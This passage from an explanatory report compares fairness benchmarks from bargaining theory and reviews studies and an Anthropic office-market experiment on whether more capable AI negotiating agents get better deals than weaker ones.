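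*x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂)

If both factors are 0.9, the seller gets 53% and the price is about $81. The small advantage from going first vanishes as the rounds get shorter. If the factors are 0.99 for the seller and 0.96 for the buyer, the seller gets 81% and the price is $92.26. The $92 sale scores slightly below zero against that benchmark.

This explains how a seller could get $92 without any trick, but it's a weak reason to call the price fair. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to the question of what a just agreement is. Real bargainers do seem to care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, in which the players had unequal discount factors, reports that fairness and learning, as well as rationality, affected the outcome. It also reports that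 a model fitted the data once it allowed for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers.

The formula is still useful for working out how much of a gap patience could explain, provided that the discount factors come from the principals. If both principals can wait equally well but someone has told the buyer's agent to hurry, the benchmark should stay near $80, so that the agent's haste shows up in the index. This matters in practice because such instructions strongly affected the shares in Liang and Xu's study.

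### A second buyer

Suppose another buyer now offers the seller $80. The seller's reservation price rises from $60 to $80 and the surplus shrinks to $20. The Nash product becomes (*p* − 80)(100 − *p*), which peaks at $90. At a price of $92, the seller gets $12 of the $20 surplus, or 60%. The index therefore drops from +30 to +10, although the buyer pays the same price for the same item.

That calculation measures the seller's gains relative to the outside offer, which bargaining theory supports only in some situations. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from impatience or from a risk that the talks will break down. If the pressure is mainly a risk of breakdown, after which the seller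 would sell to the other buyer, the $80 belongs in the formula and the Nash price is $90.

The benchmark is different if the seller can get the $80 only by choosing to leave the negotiation. In their 1989 survey, Binmore and colleagues conclude that such an offer is irrelevant unless it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. The seller would have got $80 anyway, so threatening to leave does not raise the benchmark price above $80. The seller's benchmark share of the new $20 surplus is then zero, and the $92 sale scores +60. The same outside offer can give an index of +10 or +60, so a study has to state both what a party's alternative was worth and how the party could use it.

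### The competitive price

An older idea of fairness compares the price with the value of the goods rather than comparing the two sides' gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it at least as far back as Aristotle, who argued that a just exchange involves a kind of reciprocity in value. Wertheimer's competitive price is a modern version. If the competitive price is $70, the seller's benchmark share is 25% and the $92 sale scores +55. The shop that charges everyone $70 scores zero with every customer. Finding the competitive price doesn't require knowing how much a particular buyer wants the item.

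A unique item may have no single competitive price. Binmore and colleagues analyse a sale with one seller and two buyers who value the item differently. Nobody can do better by dealing with someone else as long as the buyer who values the item more gets it and pays at least what the other buyer would have paid. If the buyers value it at $100 and $80, every price from $80 to $100 meets that condition. The $92 sale then scores +60 if $80 is taken as the fair price and −40 if $100 is.

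### The equal-capability baseline

Researchers can also find a benchmark experimentally by rerunning the same deal with equally capable agents on both sides and using the price they reach. If that price is $86, the seller's benchmark share is 65% and the index is +15. The seller would then have gained half of its 30 points above an even split against an equal opponent too. The index reflects the capability gap because the item, the information and the order of speaking stay the same.

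The closest classical theory comes to this baseline is Nash's assumption that the bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill". Equally skilled programs may still divide a surplus unevenly. In trials by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, for example, the better informed of two identical models got the smaller share.

The main difficulty is deciding which model should play both sides. Suppose the original deal was $92, two copies of the seller's strong agent settle at $86, and two copies of the buyer's weak agent settle at $78. The index is +15 against the strong pair, because the buyer could have saved $6 by using the seller's model. It is +35 against the weak pair, because the seller earned $14 more than it would have with the buyer's model. A study should report both figures and name the exact model versions, since a new release can change the baseline even when the deal stays the same. The baseline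 also doesn't reveal faults that both copies share. If every copy of a model gives in to high asking prices, two copies will agree on a high price and the index will stay low.

The benchmarks give these results for the $92 sale without the second buyer:

| Benchmark | Fair price | Seller's benchmark share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price of $70 | $70.00 | 25% | +55 |
| Equal capability, two weak agents | $78.00 | 45% | +35 |
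| Even split | $80.00 | 50% | +30 |
| Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky, money gains only | $80.00 | 50% | +30 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, cautious buyer | $84.72 | 62% | +18 |
| Equal capability, two strong agents | $86.00 | 65% | +15 |
| Nash, cautious buyer | $86.67 | 67% | +13 |
| Rubinstein, more patient seller | $92.26 | 81% | −1 |

### Why some good deals must fail

These calculations assume that somebody knows both reservation prices, but traders usually know only their own and have good reason to hide it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can fully overcome this problem when the two valuations are private, independent, and drawn from continuous, overlapping ranges. If both sides act in their own interest, no rules can bring about every worthwhile trade, leave both sides willing to take part, and do without an outside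 subsidy all at once.

In their main example, both valuations are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even under the best possible rules, a trade happens only if the buyer values the item at least 1/4 more than the seller does, so about 44% of worthwhile trades fail. These are the least valuable trades, so the loss is only about 16% of the possible gains.

A simple game reaches this limit. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. If the range of possible values and costs is stretched to run from $0 to $200, then in equilibrium the invented seller, whose cost is $60, asks for $90, and the invented buyer, who values the item at $100, bids $83.33. They make no deal and lose $40 of surplus, although both played as well as they could and neither took anything from the other.

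Failed deals alone therefore do not show abuse, although abuse can cause more of them. Myerson and Satterthwaite also consider a broker who controls the trade and wants the highest profit. The broker lets a trade happen only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, so three-quarters of the worthwhile trades fail and half of the possible gains are lost. An investigator should compare the failure rate with that of equally capable agents under the same conditions, not with zero.

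Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the theorem depends on an assumption about how people value money, and that efficient trade becomes possible if risk aversion or the effects of wealth are large enough. This exception probably matters more for the sale of a house than for a $92 purchase.

### Choosing a benchmark to fit the complaint

Wertheimer's account of exploitation calls for the competitive price as the baseline, and so do legal tests that start from market value. An even split fits the view that both sides have equal claims to what they create together. Kates's cake argument comes close to that view but doesn't settle how large the shares should be. If having a weak agent is the kind of vulnerability that concerns Goodin, comparing the deal with the equal-capability baseline, where both agents are strong, shows roughly how much the buyer lost by having a weak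 one.

On Vrousalis's account, exploitation depends on power, and so on what the buyer would lose by walking away, which means that no fair price can settle whether a deal is exploitative. The Nash solution fits this account especially badly because its fair price already includes the advantage of having better alternatives. Ferguson's account can use any of the benchmarks but needs a margin of error, because Ferguson excuses small gains that nobody could have noticed.

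For the narrower question of whether stronger AI agents take more because they are stronger, the equal-capability baseline is the best choice because it is the only one of these benchmarks that isolates capability. But using it means treating whatever two equal agents would agree on as fair. An experimenter who has set the reservation prices can also report the even split without running more trials. A large gap between the even split and the baseline is a sign that something other than capability favours one side.

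## Do stronger AI agents take more in simulated negotiations?

In simulated bargaining, a strong language model usually gets a better price than a weak one. Within a single study, its advantage can range from almost nothing to about a seventh of the surplus, and some of the most capable models do badly in one of the two roles. The studies are hard to compare because they measure ability and outcomes differently, and in several of them strong agents rarely face weak ones.

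### What a weak agent cost its principal

Zhu and colleagues had nine models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3, bargain with one another and with copies of themselves, each as both buyer and seller. They sampled 50 products and tested five buyer budgets for each, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Their main measure, the discount from the retail price, doesn't show how the agents split the surplus, because the simulation doesn't specify what an item is worth to the buyer. A budget only limits spending, and the sellers' costs were GPT-4o's estimates.

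To measure the financial effect of a capability gap, the study used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as the weak ones. Two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other were the baseline. The comparison covers 39 cases in which all seven pairings reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail | Average price against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
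| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Paying 2% more matters because the strong buyer negotiated only 6.1% off the retail price. GPT-3.5 gave up about half of that discount.

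Weak sellers lost a larger share of their profit than the reported percentages suggest. The percentages are changes in the average payment, so they measure falls in price, although Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI's summary both describe them as lower profits. In the invented sale, a price 14.1% below $80 is about $68.70, which cuts the seller's profit from $20 to $8.70 and gives the strong buyer 78% of the surplus. Against an even split, the exploitation index is therefore about 28 points, not the 7 points calculated earlier from the summary's wording. For weak buyers, it is still at most 4 points.

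Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The choice of seller's model also mattered more in the full tournament. With GPT-3.5 selling, changing the buyer's model moved the discount by only 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 buying, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points. This may be partly because the baseline price was already close to retail. A weak buyer could not do much worse without paying more than retail, while a weak seller could accept a much lower price.

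Some weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3% and 5.8%. These failures do not follow strength exactly, since GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, in 0.4% of cases, while o3 did so in 2.7%. Exceeding the budget is also not always a bad purchase, because an item can be worth more than the budget for it. The loss was clearer when buyers' agents revealed generous budgets. Sellers' agents then quoted prices near the budget, and some buyers' agents paid more than retail. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never did.

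### One index across three games

Zhang and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. Besides capability, they varied the number of agents (up to ten) and how much the agents' interests conflicted.

Zhang and colleagues designed three games, in which agents divide up items, negotiate a diplomatic treaty, or decide which shared projects to fund (participatory budgeting). In a Princeton thesis version of the work from April 2026, they define an exploitation index that compares what the stronger agent gets with a fair outcome. For items and treaties, the fair outcome is the Nash solution. For budgeting, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays for a shared good in proportion to how much it values a little more of it.

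The difference in benchmarks affects comparisons between the games. Suppose a project costs $60 and is worth $80 to the stronger agent and $40 to the weaker one, so funding it creates a $60 surplus. If they pay in proportion to these values, the stronger agent pays $40 and the weaker one $20, which gives the stronger agent its Lindahl share, two-thirds of the surplus. Now suppose the stronger agent negotiates its contribution down to $30. It gains $50, or 83% of the surplus, which is 17 points above its Lindahl share. The Nash solution computed from money gains would give each agent $30, so the same deal would score 33 points. A lower index in the budgeting game could therefore come from a benchmark that already allows unequal gains.

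As capability rose, both the joint gains and the amount that stronger agents extracted increased. Joint gains were smaller when the agents' interests conflicted more. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of frontier models at the time, so a principal choosing between two leading models could already have been choosing between fair and exploitative play.

Results also varied by game. The April thesis reports the strongest signs of exploitation in item allocation and treaties, while in budgeting, failures to coordinate when money was scarce were more of a problem. The later conference paper reports that outcomes were more stable across capability gaps in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Both could be true, since an advantage can be large without growing much as the gap widens, but it would be rash to treat treaties as either especially safe or especially dangerous.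 In preliminary experiments with more than two agents, the stronger agents' advantage could persist and sometimes grow, partly because agents formed coalitions.

This is the best evidence for a general trend because it covers so many models, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair. Thirty models form 435 pairs. If 5,000 games were spread evenly across those pairs and the three types of game, each pair would play each type fewer than four times, and even less often at any one level of conflict.

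### When the two agents swap roles

In the supply-chain game that Liang and Xu used, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, with three capability tiers for each company.

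Most of the 9,840 negotiations paired a model with itself. Only 1,920 paired different models, and 480 of those matched a stronger model with a weaker one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini. This small part of the study is the direct test of a capability gap, and it includes both equal-capability baselines. Two copies of GPT-5.2 gave the buyer 37.9% of the surplus, and two copies of GPT-5-mini gave the buyer 41.9%. The exploitation index can be calculated from these figures:

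| GPT-5.2's role against GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2's share | Index against two GPT-5.2 agents | Index against two GPT-5-mini agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 64.8% | +2.7 | +6.7 |
| Buyer | 52.3% | +14.4 | +10.4 |

The stronger model took more than its benchmark share in both roles. In the invented sale, with its $40 surplus, that advantage would be worth about $1 to $6. The smallest advantage, 2.7 percentage points, may well be due to chance. Surplus shares varied widely between negotiations, and by a rough calculation a gap of that size between two sets of 240 negotiations is only about one standard error.

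As in Zhu and colleagues' study, sellers lost much more than buyers by using the weaker model. Buyers having little left to lose can't fully explain the difference this time, because the buyer still got 38% of the surplus when both sides used GPT-5.2. Instructions about patience had the largest effect on the split in the study as a whole, and they also mattered more than capability in the GPT pairings. Changing the instructions moved the buyer's share from about 26% to 67%, while swapping the models' roles moved it by 17 points.

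The pattern is much less tidy across companies. Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' flagship models with one another. Combined with the results for identical pairs, their figures show the buyer's share of the surplus for every combination:

| Seller's agent | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
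| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu call Gemini-3-Pro the strongest model in pairings across companies, partly because it averaged 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer. That average includes its deals with Qwen3-Max, which conceded far more as a seller than the other two models did. Against any given seller, Qwen3-Max got more as a buyer than Gemini-3-Pro did. Qwen3-Max was therefore the best buyer and the worst seller of the three, while GPT-5.2 was the worst buyer and about as good a seller as Gemini-3-Pro. No single ranking of bargaining strength fits these results, so a study that tested the models only as buyers could reach the opposite conclusion from one that tested them only as sellers.

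The results also show that the equal-capability baseline can depend heavily on which model sets it. GPT-5.2 took 66.4% of the surplus when it bought from Qwen3-Max. That is 28.5 points more than a buyer gets when both agents are GPT-5.2, but 25 points less than when both are Qwen3-Max. So GPT-5.2 exploited Qwen3-Max by the first baseline but took less than the baseline share by the second, although both models are flagships. In the invented sale, two copies of GPT-5.2 would settle at about $85 and two copies of Qwen3-Max at about $63. The baseline works reasonably well within one model family, where its two versions differ by only 4 points. Between families, it may mostly measure differences in bargaining habits.

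### Does capability make deals more even?

Liang and Xu also write that capability "promotes balanced outcomes rather than partisan ones", which seems to contradict the other findings. The remark comes from an additional test in which they doubled the retail price to $120, which tripled the margin to be divided. Only the OpenAI models took part, each bargaining with itself.

| Model on both sides | Buyer's share, $60 retail price | Buyer's share, $120 retail price |
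|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.7% |

At the higher price, GPT-4o-mini's buyers earned more on average than GPT-5.2's ($2,782 against $2,059), even after allowing for failed and loss-making deals. But GPT-4o-mini's buyers faced equally weak sellers, so the test can't show that a principal would do better by sending GPT-4o-mini to bargain with GPT-5.2, or that a strong agent would treat a weak one fairly.

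The numbers also don't support the claim about balance very well. GPT-5-mini, the middle model, came closest to an even split at both prices, and GPT-5.2 was the furthest from it at the lower price. GPT-5.2's split was stable, though, and barely moved when the surplus grew, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 27 points. An unstable agent is risky for its principal, but it may be as likely to get the larger share as the smaller one.

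*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looks at evenness in another way. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks based on online shopping, taxi rides, food delivery and flat rentals. Agents negotiate over terms such as delivery time or lease length as well as price, so they can create surplus by trading a term one side cares about for one the other cares about. Five models each played both buyer and seller.

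Agents reached agreement easily, but rarely on a good contract. The average deal achieved between 57% and 67% of the greatest possible joint surplus, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 5 points of the maximum most often, in 21.2% of its agreements, but only 8.5% of its agreements were both that efficient and reasonably even. GPT-5.4 came that close in 14.5% of its agreements, and 8.1% were both efficient and even. A contract that achieves the full surplus counts as reasonably even if neither side gets more than about 72% of it. In the invented sale, any price from about $71 to $89 would pass this test, and $92 would fail.

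About 60% of Claude's efficient deals were therefore lopsided, against 44% of GPT-5.4's. Both sides used the same model, so no stronger agent was taking advantage of a weaker one. Counting lopsided deals is therefore not enough to detect exploitation. AgenticPay supports the idea that better models create more value, since the three proprietary models beat both open ones on joint surplus, but it doesn't show which would get the better deal if they negotiated with each other.

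A theoretical benchmark can mislead in a similar way. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between identical models, flagship buyers took 15.9 points more than the game's theoretical equilibrium gives them, while buyers from the weakest tier took 0.8 points more. Someone who treated the equilibrium as the fair share would conclude that flagship buyers exploited their sellers, even though both sides used the same model.

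### General ability and bargaining skill

General measures of capability, such as a model's size or public rating, are useful here only if they predict bargaining skill. Several results suggest that they predict it only weakly.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model. Each side knew only its own reservation price, and in some cases no profitable deal existed. Agents could send ordinary messages but made binding offers through a separate command, so the researchers didn't have to guess whether a price in a message was an offer.

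The most successful model had the highest surplus share and the highest deal rate. It opened with extreme offers and then conceded gradually, so it kept more from counterparties who would accept a high price without losing those who wouldn't. A more cautious model that conceded quickly had the lowest surplus share and the lowest deal rate as a buyer. Bargaining hard for better prices therefore doesn't necessarily cause more talks to fail. Better bargainers also performed more consistently across cheap and expensive items, while weaker ones did well only when the gap between the buyer's and seller's reservation prices was wide enough to leave room for mistakes.

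Bergemann and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, first to imitate examples of negotiations. This roughly doubled their share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a frontier model then brought the deals back but gave up some of the extra surplus. The same model could therefore look weak or strong depending on when in its training it was tested, even though its number of parameters stayed the same.

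Even very large language models can lose negotiations to programs that cannot process language. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) simulated a freight market in which carriers offer to move shippers' goods. Each agent negotiates with several counterparties at once, and a matching procedure then decides which of the agreed deals go ahead. The study included nine specialised negotiators, some with fixed rules and others that searched, calculated or learned from practice. It also tested nine language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, alongside three of the specialised negotiators. Each language model ran for 40 simulated days in each role.

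The two strongest of those programs were one that chose offers by calculating their expected value and one that had learned to imitate good offers. The language models did significantly worse than these two in 32 of 36 comparisons and never significantly better. Larger language models did not always do better than smaller ones. Among carriers, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters lost more money than models from the same family with 1 or 1.5 billion, even after allowing for how often each got a match. But among shippers, the Llama models improved steadily with size, and the 70-billion-parameter version had the highest average profit of all, although its lead was not statistically significant.

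The tournament shows that an agent can be a strong bargainer without any general ability, but it doesn't show that specialised programs would beat today's best language models. All nine language models date from early 2025 or before, and they ran on a single workstation, where the largest DeepSeek model timed out on almost every call. The specialised programs could also see how their other negotiations were going, while the language models' prompts covered only the current one. The comparisons are between agents on the same side of the market, so a language model that "lost" to a program earned less than the program did from the same counterparties, but didn't necessarily lose money to it.

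*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports something similar for five one-round games without haggling, including a sealed-bid auction and a contest between two producers. IBM's smallest Granite model, with 3 billion parameters, did better in all five than the Granite models with 8 and 30 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did better than one with 70 billion in every game. These games don't reward the same things as negotiation, so they are only indirect evidence, but they make it harder to assume that larger models are more strategically skilled.

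Extra reasoning also seems to be an unreliable advantage, as Zhang and colleagues found. Liang and Xu tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. At the highest level, it reached agreement in 2.53 rounds instead of 2.95, and the buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, though that drop could be due to chance. Because both sides used the same reasoning effort, the test shows that two agents that think longer finish sooner, but not whether an agent that thinks longer would beat one that doesn't.

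### Comparing the studies

| Study | Did strong agents face weak ones? | Measure of ability | Measure of outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Model and size | Discount from retail, profit | Stronger side got better prices, especially against weak sellers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | LMArena score, amount of reasoning | Joint gains, distance from Nash or Lindahl | Higher joint gains and more extraction |
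| Liang and Xu | In 480 negotiations | Tier within each company | Surplus share | Stronger side took more within one family, but rank failed across companies |
| Bergemann and colleagues | Yes, among five frontier models | Results in the tournament itself | Surplus share, deal rate | The best bargainer led on both |
| Liu and colleagues (AgenticPay) | No | Choice of model | Joint surplus and evenness | Efficient deals were often lopsided |
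| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | Indirectly | Type of program, model size | Profit, including unmatched days | Specialised programs beat most language models |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from studies that didn't pair stronger agents with weaker ones. The remaining studies agree that the stronger agent tends to gain when the two models are related or far apart in ability. They disagree about models of similar rank from different companies, where habits and roles seem to matter more than general ability. Bergemann and colleagues rank models by their bargaining results, which avoids having to choose an outside measure, but the models ranked strongest this way would be expected to bargain best. A fairer test would measure bargaining skill in one set of negotiations and use it to predict the split in another, against different counterparties.

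What a capable agent can do depends on the type of game. When only the price is open, as in Zhu and colleagues' study, a better price for one side is always worse for the other. When agents also negotiate quantity or delivery date, a capable agent can make the deal more valuable, and its counterparty may share in the gain. As a rough check, in the supply-chain pairings a GPT-5-mini buyer earned an average of $655 against another GPT-5-mini and $562 against GPT-5.2. The two sides' combined average profit rose from about $1,432 to $1,493, so GPT-5.2 made the deals more valuable but left the weaker buyer $93 worse off. With GPT-5.2 as the buyer, the combined profit rose to about $1,504, while the GPT-5-mini seller's profit fell from $777 to $680.

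Replacing a GPT-5-mini seller with GPT-5.2 earned the seller an extra $154. About $61 of this came from an increase in the pair's total gains, and the other $93 came from the weaker buyer. These are probably the clearest figures in the literature on whether capability creates value or transfers it from the other side.

### What happens to the failed deals

Most studies exclude failed negotiations when they calculate surplus shares, and this can change which agent looks strongest. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, o3 got the best prices in both roles, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5.

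A few loss-making deals, with shares above 100%, can also distort an average. In the supply-chain game, 36.2% of the agreements GPT-4o-mini reached with itself lost money for one side. Liang and Xu drop such deals from their analysis of what determines the split, which is statistically reasonable but removes the cases in which one side was treated worst.

In AgenticPay, the gap between models depends on how failed talks and loss-making contracts are counted. Among agreed contracts, the best model achieved 67% of the greatest possible surplus and the worst 57%. When failed talks and loss-making contracts count as zero, the figures are 54% and 29%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 25.

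Counting a failure as zero can also make a bad agent look better than it is. In the freight tournament, the largest DeepSeek model got a match on only about 3% of days as a carrier. It still significantly outperformed the simplest rule-based program, because that program nearly always got a match but lost an average of $61 a day, while the model's unmatched days counted as zero.

The choice matters most for training that makes an agent tougher. Suppose a seller's agent in the invented sale closes 90% of its talks but gets only 25% of the surplus, or $10 a deal. After training, it gets $20 a deal but closes only 60%. Its average gain per negotiation rises from $9 to $12, while the buyer's falls from $27 to $12. The exploitation index is now zero because every completed deal is an even split, even though the buyer loses $15 per negotiation and the seller gains only $3.

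## What happened when AI agents of unequal strength traded people's own goods?

In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment called Project Deal, a week-long classifieds market for employees in its San Francisco office. Claude models did all the buying and selling. The goods belonged to the employees and ranged from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. In most simulated sales, by contrast, researchers invent the goods and decide what they are worth.

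Claude first interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100. After the trading, the company gave them a gift card worth $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent. The agents met on Slack, an office messaging service, where a program went through them in random order and let each one list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents could not consult the people they represented.

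Four copies of this market ran in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The volunteers did not know that the models differed, or which copy would count. The copy that counted was all-Opus, so no one lost money through having a weaker agent. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the four copies together produced 782 deals.

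Project Deal assigned models to people at random, which makes its results better evidence than records from an ordinary market would be. People who pay for a better agent may also own better goods or give clearer instructions, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the agent's effect.

### Prices for the same item

Across the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more than Haiku on average. A broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 through Opus and $35 through Haiku.

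That average takes no account of who was buying, so Anthropic also ran a regression, a calculation that estimates several influences on the price at once. In simplified form:

price = item's usual price + run's price level + *s* (if Opus sells) + *b* (if Opus buys) + chance

The first term, called an item fixed effect, makes the calculation compare each item, such as the ruby or the bike, only with itself. The second, a run fixed effect, removes overall price differences between copies of the market. The coefficient *s* is then the average change in an item's price when its seller has Opus instead of Haiku, and *b* is the average change when its buyer does. Only the 161 items that sold at least twice can contribute to the estimates, because an item that sold once has no other sale to compare with. The two all-Opus markets help to estimate each item's usual price, though they provide no direct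 evidence about Haiku.

Opus sellers got $2.68 more for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price across all runs, which was $20.05. The ranges below are rough 95% confidence intervals calculated from Anthropic's p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value | Rough 95% range |
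|---|---|---|---|
| Price received, same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 | +$0.30 to +$5.10 |
| Price paid, same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |
| Price received, 44 items sold by both models | +$3.64 | 0.011 | +$0.90 to +$6.40 |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 | +0.8 to +3.3 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to +13.5 points |

The direction of the price effects is fairly certain, but their size is not. An Opus seller's advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 30 cents to $5. The range for buyers may be too narrow, because the regression accounts for similarities among deals by the same seller but not among purchases by the same buyer's agent.

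Completed deals also weren't a random sample of possible deals. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents found better opportunities, which could have happened with the ruby. Opus asked for $60 and several interested buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. If the bidding also brought the ruby to someone who wanted it more, part of the extra $30 was new surplus. The bike is a clearer case of a transfer because the same person bought it each time and paid every extra dollar. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent was Opus too. It had announced that it could spend up to $100, and when the seller's agent asked for about $75, it offered $55 and agreed to split the difference.

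Two extra deals per person is a large effect, since the average participant took part in about 5.7 deals per run, counting both sales and purchases. But this compares people in the same market, so it doesn't mean that Opus created two trades per person that would not otherwise have happened. If an Opus agent buys a lamp that a Haiku agent was about to buy, the Opus agent has one more deal and the Haiku agent one fewer, but the market's total stays the same. The run totals show no obvious sign that stronger agents made the whole market trade more. The real run, in which every agent was Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs, one of them also all-Opus, averaged 199.

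### Why the raw price gap is twice as large

Opus sold to Haiku at an average price of $24.18 and to Opus at $18.63. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that the regression attributes to the buyer's model, so it should not be read as the cost of sending a weak agent to buy from a strong one.

Raw average prices depend on which goods people bought as well as how much they paid for each. Suppose a market sells only books and bikes, Opus buyers pay $10 for a book and $60 for a bike, and Haiku buyers pay $2.45 more for either. If bikes make up 17% of Opus buyers' purchases and 23% of Haiku buyers' purchases, the average prices are $18.50 and $23.95. More than half of that $5.45 gap comes from the slightly different mix of goods. In Project Deal, a handful of expensive items could easily have skewed the averages this way, because the median price was only $12. The two averages may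 also cover different markets, because Opus sold to Haiku only in the mixed runs but sold to Opus in all four runs.

The remaining $3.10 may not be just an accident of the mix, though. Comparing each item with itself detects only overpaying for the same item. A Haiku agent might buy a $24 board game when its principal would have been just as happy with one for $18. That costs the principal $6, but the regression counts none of it if Opus would also have paid $24 for the first game. The regression as Anthropic describes it also gives the buyer's model a single effect, whoever is selling. If Haiku buyers overpay more when the seller is Opus than when it is another Haiku, $2.45 is too low for sales from Opus to Haiku, the pairing that matters most here. Estimating a separate effect for each of the four pairings would settle this but would need more deals.

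### From dollars to surplus shares

If the two effects are additive, an item that two Haiku agents would trade at $20 would sell for $22.68 when Opus sells to Haiku, $17.55 when Haiku sells to Opus, and $20.23 between two Opus agents. In Liang and Xu's pairings across companies, the choice of equal-capability baseline could reverse the conclusion. Here it changes the baseline price by only 23 cents, although with errors of this size the true difference could well be a few dollars.

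Turning the price effects into an exploitation index requires knowing the surplus in each deal, which the price alone doesn't reveal. In the invented sale, if the Opus seller gained the same number of dollars, $2.45 to $2.68, its share of the $40 surplus would rise by 6 or 7 percentage points. If it gained the same percentage of the price, it would get about $10 or $11 more, a rise of 24 to 27 points. The price data don't favour either conversion. Second-hand goods might have large surpluses relative to their prices, since someone clearing out a closet may accept very little, and that would make the shifts in surplus share smaller.

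In the interviews, sellers gave their minimum prices and buyers were asked what they would pay, which is some of the information needed. Anthropic used the minimum prices in one analysis to measure how much of the gap between the minimum and the asking price an agent secured. This is close to a share of the surplus, but it depends on how high the asking price was. In the invented sale, where the seller's minimum is $60, a seller that gets $92 has secured 91% of the gap if it asked for $95 but only 53% if it asked for $120, even though its share of the surplus is 80% in both cases.

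Using the buyers' stated limits as well would give a rough surplus share for at least some deals. The figures would be imprecise because the limits came from a ten-minute interview, in which people often described a kind of thing they wanted and could hardly price a specific item, such as a jack-o'-lantern painted on cardboard, and because they were spending money their employer had just given them.

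### What the participants thought

Before revealing which market was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets and asked for their opinions in a survey. Of the 69 participants, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages could hide unfair deals, because ratings on opposite sides of 4 cancel out. If the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user who overpaid for one item and undersold another could have rated the first deal 2 and the second 6, for an average of 4. The spread of the ratings, or separate averages for purchases and sales, would be more informative.

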